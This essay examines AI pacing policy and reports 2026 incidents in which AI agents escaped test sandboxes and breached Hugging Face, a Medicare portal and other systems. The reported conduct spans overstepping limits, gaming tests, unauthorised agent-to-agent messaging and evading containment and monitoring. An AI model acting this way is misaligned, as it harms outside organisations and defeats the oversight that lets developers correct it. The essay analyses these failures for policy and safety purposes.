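Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he was wrong. This is a good objection. Amodei also leads a company with a large commercial interest in continuing, so his promise to stop would be more credible if he said in advance what evidence would trigger it.

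### From disclosure to permission

Anthropic had earlier asked for much lighter rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so detailed rules would probably have imposed useless duties and missed the real risks. The company therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. By 2026 he thought that models' ability to attack computer systems had settled the question, and he proposed rules closer to US aircraft regulation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

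According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the detailed version of Anthropic's plan would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This partly addresses the fear, shared by prof serious, that established companies favour regulation because it keeps out competitors. Regulators would review the thresholds at least once a year. The plan also includes spending on defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks, so it combines restriction with resilience.

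Much depends on whether the company or the government has to act first. Under a licence, a company must wait until the regulator is satisfied. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn, the Commerce Department would instead have asked a federal court to block a dangerous model, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the department were slow or lacked proof, the company could go ahead.

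Amodei's November proposals also covered the period before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* says they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this inadequate and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Such a ban needs a definition that a regulator can apply before anyone builds the system, since it may be too late to enforce the ban afterward.

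### How much evidence should come first?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by many governments, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that has already arrived. AI makes the dilemma worse than usual because abilities can appear faster than researchers can study them.

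"Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and others, argues that evidence should guide AI rules and that governments should help produce it. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require more disclosure, and protect independent researchers who look for faults. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), are more suspicious of the term "evidence-based". They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more evidence to delay regulation, and that AI companies control much of the information about their own products.

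The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because both groups, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, support rules meant mainly to produce information. A duty to report incidents, for example, is a small burden if AI turns out to be harmless. The remaining dispute is whether a government should ever block a model on a plausible argument alone. Randall's suggestion that stronger remedies need stronger evidence is relevant to this question, but it does not help when the first clear evidence of a danger would be the catastrophe itself.

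The information must also be able to show either danger or a lack of it. Lawfare quotes Amodei's condition that an honest search for danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Rules that make companies report only failures would not meet this condition, because nobody could tell how often the models had worked properly.

### Do weak systems show how strong ones will fail?

OpenAI's policy and Amodei's both assume that they do, at least from one generation to the next. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes how this assumption could fail. AI might speed up AI research so much that dangerous new abilities emerge just as existing safety techniques stop working. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out, and they already know this technique is at risk. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports a warning from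 OpenAI's Greg Brockman that it may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

A few generations of AI models without surprises would not settle the matter, just as the foam strike that the space shuttle Atlantis survived did not show that foam was harmless. A better test is for researchers to predict how a new model will fail before they examine it. They can also train models to hide a goal and see whether other researchers, who do not know the goal, can find it.

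### Does attack or defence gain more?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have usually gained more than attackers from tools that find flaws in software. Programs that find flaws far better than people do have been free for years, and software companies use them to repair their own products first. They concede that, for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down large websites.

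But after a flaw is found, defenders must also install the repair. Suppose a company publishes a repair, and an attacker who studies it needs 5 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. A hospital that takes 60 days to install the repair is exposed for 55 days. If AI reduces the attacker's time to 1 day and the hospital changes nothing, it is exposed for 59 days. If AI also helps the hospital install repairs in 10 days, the exposure falls to 9 days. The outcome depends on how quickly the slowest defenders adopt the new tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory is that organisations adopt AI slowly. They acknowledge that attackers do not face the same delay. This is a reason to fund the hospital's defences, as they propose, but also to give defenders a new model some months before everybody else.

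Restricting AI can also weaken defenders. *AI is not normal technology*, which rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis, agrees that a country should not slow its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking. Biology may favour attackers more than software does, because nobody can send a repair to every human body overnight.

### How fast do capabilities spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that other developers soon learn to build what the leaders have built, but that most organisations take decades to make full use of it. Their case against restriction depends on rapid spread among developers, and their confidence in gradual learning depends on slow adoption by everyone else. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption will be slow, at least for advanced AI.

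If hospitals need 18 months to prepare for a new ability and restrictions delay its spread by only four, the delay covers less than a quarter of the time they need. Supporters of restriction can reply that governments could lengthen the delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures that Amodei favours against China: limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised "distillation" (training one model on another's outputs). He needs these measures to succeed because a country that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

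### Can anyone take a model back?

Both sides accept that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. A company that keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet can withdraw it within hours, unless somebody steals a copy. Publishing the weights is therefore irreversible in the economists' sense, and waiting has option value because a developer that waits can still publish later.

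Narayanan and Kapoor answer that waiting also sacrifices benefits, because open models let independent researchers study AI's faults and help small organisations defend themselves. They would judge a release by its "marginal risk", the harm it adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is the right comparison for a single release, but it can mislead over a series, because each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last one published. A developer could reduce this problem by first offering a model online and having testers remove its safeguards to see what others could do with the weights.

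The table lists observations that ought to change people's minds on these four questions.

| Question | Should move people toward resilience | Should move people toward restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Do weak systems show how strong ones will fail? | Researchers correctly predict new models' failures, and can find hidden goals in each larger generation | A safety method that worked for several generations suddenly fails |
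| Does attack or defence gain more? | Successful attacks on hospitals and small firms fall once they have the new tools | Attacks are still rising a year or more after defenders got the tools |
| How fast do capabilities spread? | Rivals catch up within months despite well-enforced controls | Controls widen the gap to several years |
| Can anyone take a model back? | Powerful open models circulate for years without adding serious harm, or developers invent safeguards that users cannot remove | Investigators trace a disaster to an open model that the attackers could not have done without |

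Yudkowsky and Soares would give little weight to most of the evidence for resilience, because it would come from systems that people could still control. They would also say that the sudden failure of a safety method is a useful warning only if the system is too weak to take advantage of the failure.

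## Are AI failures found and corrected in time?

Real failures now provide some evidence on this dispute. During 2026 several developers reported that AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments or gone beyond their instructions. Trial and error works only when errors are bearable and feedback is prompt and clear. For each failure, it therefore matters how severe it was, how soon somebody noticed it, how clearly people understood it, and whether the correction held.

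### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests on isolated computers and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

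| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from start of breach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of it | −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off, but staff on call decide that the tests can continue | −14 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down | −6 |
| 7 July | Tests resume | −4 |
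| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it | 5 |
| 19 July | Another alert goes off at OpenAI | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
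| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back | 48 |

The damage was limited. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some internal data and four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

But containment had failed, and the damage stayed small mostly because the agents were looking for the answers to their test. They had gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's systems, so agents trying to destroy data could probably have done far more harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had an answer that would have earned full marks. They carried on, on the mistaken assumption that OpenAI's marking program would check how they had found it.

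### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details its agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Nine days from attack to attribution is fairly quick, but 55 days had passed since agents first reached the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May also saw them leaving messages for one another, but the leaders who dealt with the July shutdown did not grasp the significance of this. They treated the shutdown as an ordinary security problem, closed the gaps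 they knew about and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day, because the repair had closed one way out but had not changed what they were trying to do. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, somebody had seen the problem, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

### How well people understood it

Once OpenAI started looking, it could explain the breach in more detail than investigators can explain most accidents, because its models write out their reasoning. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI concluded that four habits had combined: cheating, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

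The evidence about impossible tasks is particularly good. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed when asking one another for help.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published their own 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of how the behaviour developed in May and June therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's analysis.

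### Whether the correction held

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test computers and extended its monitoring, which had focused on the runs the company considered riskiest. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20 per cent as much as the work it covers.

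OpenAI's early tests of these changes were encouraging. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the July test and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, the next model OpenAI planned to release, never did. As with a regulatory sandbox, though, a limited number of tests can miss rare problems. OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. But staff had improved the monitoring using what they learned from the breach, so this is better evidence that it can catch a similar breach than a new kind.

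On 20 September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent 18 questions about its task to an outside chatbot. This did little or no harm, and Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) calls it less severe than earlier incidents. But OpenAI's safety case for the run relied on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false, though the second was closer to the truth, since an alert did reach a member of staff. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which left people unsure whether it ought to stop. Somebody stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, five times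 the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts.

In August OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to let an agent reach the internet, but in September a single gap let one do so. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the incident. It also abandoned the model, even though training had already been penalising this behaviour correctly.

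OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agencies found no sign that agents had obtained anything secret. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company said it expected to need more.

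### Eighty-four days

The slowest known disclosure took 84 days. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, September 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government learned of this on 10 September.

Such a delay can include both the time the developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell the victim. A legal deadline for reporting shortens only the second part. If a company takes 80 days to notice an incident and must report it within three days of noticing, the victim can still go uninformed for 83 days. The first part can be shortened only by better monitoring or by victims who detect the intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face did.

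The public may never hear of some incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes Sam Altman as saying that when agents find weaknesses in other companies, those companies will decide whether to reveal them. That is sensible while a weakness can still be exploited, but it makes any public list of incidents incomplete.

### Two readings of the same record

A supporter of trial and error can point out that society survived all of these errors and that they led to real changes. Nobody had planned for agents working together against their developer's wishes. After they did, OpenAI stopped training, spent heavily on monitoring and published a detailed account that its competitors could learn from. Detection also became much faster. In the spring and summer, OpenAI took 55 days from the first unauthorised use of the internet to understand what was happening.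 In September it took hours.

A supporter of restriction can answer that the same kind of failure kept happening, at more than one company. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had seen similar escapes in its own testing, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during cybersecurity tests, most involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also paused some of its training. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

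The record supports the first reading on detection and the second on containment. It is much weaker evidence about severity, because most of these agents did harm only in the course of trying to finish a task, while people who use AI to attack others intend harm. According to an opinion article in Mint, an apparently AI-aided attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in late November. More capable agents can also do more harm in the two and a half hours before somebody stops them.

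### What the new laws would reveal

The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes American politicians as deadlocked over AI, with President Trump dismissing warnings about it as a hoax. Several states have acted without waiting for Congress.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act is closer to licensing, since it imposes duties on companies before they sell AI for "high-risk" uses such as choosing whom to hire. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). In September 2026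 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

| Rule | Strategy | What it would reveal | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Disclosure and monitoring | Safety plans and critical incidents | Within 15 days of discovering an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The plans to everyone, the incident reports to state officials |
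| RAISE Act (New York) | Disclosure and monitoring | Safety plans and incidents | From January 2027, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | The plans to everyone, the incident reports to state officials |
| Illinois law | Independent checking | Weaknesses in a developer's safety practices | From 2028 | Auditors first |
| EU high-risk duties | Requirements before sale | How a company tested a system and controlled its risks | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Regulators |
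| White House accord | Voluntary self-control | Whatever the auditor and the board committee find | No legal deadline | The company itself, with no legal duty to publish |

These deadlines would not have brought news of the Hugging Face breach any sooner. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July, one day after discovering it. California's deadline would have been 4 August and New York's 23 July, counting from the discovery.

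The more useful information was what OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June, and probably none of these rules would have led the company to report it. Most of California's definition of a critical incident concerns deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that leaves a message for another agent would probably not qualify. By contrast, the airlines' confidential reporting scheme is valuable largely because it collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody.

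Rules that apply only when a company sells a model would also not have covered the research model behind most of the breach, because it was never for sale. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would apply earlier. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step.

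Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects to Amodei's earlier preference for starting with disclosure, because he also expected "powerful AI" within a year or two. If he was right about the timing, the evidence from disclosure might arrive too late for a legislature to use. He partly concedes this in his later proposals. Still, legislatures can pass disclosure laws sooner than stricter ones, and a stricter law would need much of the same information.

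### Promises to stop

Some developers have tried to decide in advance what would make them stop, using conditional commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place or will not proceed. Work can continue at full speed until there is evidence of danger, and the company does not have to choose its response during a crisis. This approach requires a clear threshold, a test that shows when a model has crossed it, and managers who will accept the result.

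Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was an early example. It set safeguard levels, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories, for increasingly dangerous models, and the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. But Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

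One argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when the race is close, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety. Amodei says only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so the promise to pause may seldom apply.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, did lead to a delay. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, which is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On 7 August OpenAI said its Astra model might have reached this level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow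 Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

The commitment worked in that it changed what OpenAI did, but the company itself chose the threshold, judged the evidence and decided 25 days later that it had done enough. The threshold also concerned a model's capabilities, while the warnings of May and June were about how agents were actually behaving. OpenAI began to draw up triggers for bad behaviour only after the breach.

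### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had raised the safety and security standard it wanted to meet before training, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The search was evidently serious, but the figure would be more informative if Anthropic had said how many of the problems were dangerous.

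This is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, and it could use up much of a company's lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would take nearly half of that. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but this rise gives no support to the idea that investors will always punish a delay.

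The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides when the delay ends. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Outsiders cannot tell from this what would satisfy him. OpenAI's conditions for ending its September pause were more specific, since it had to confirm one repair and carry out more test attacks, but OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had met them.

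### Measuring harm independently

In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), Esmer of the Wharton School and Ozel of the University of Texas want a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. They think the argument in Washington about whether to slow down has drawn attention away from the question of what harm AI is doing.

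Standard definitions matter because raw counts can mislead. Suppose company A reports 10 incidents in a million agent runs, and company B reports 4 in 100,000. A reported more incidents, but B's reported rate is four times as high. If A's monitors catch 80 per cent of incidents and B's catch only 20 per cent, B's true rate is 16 times A's. If a regulator published only the counts, A would appear worse, partly because it detects more of its incidents, and both companies would have a reason to monitor less.

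An independent verifier could estimate how many incidents the monitors miss by running two different monitors over the same records, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first monitor finds 20 incidents, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second monitor caught half of the first one's incidents. If it caught half of all incidents, the total is about 30. The two monitors together found 25, so they missed about 5. The estimate will be too low if both monitors tend to miss the same incidents, as they might if both rely on the models' written reasoning and that reasoning becomes less complete.
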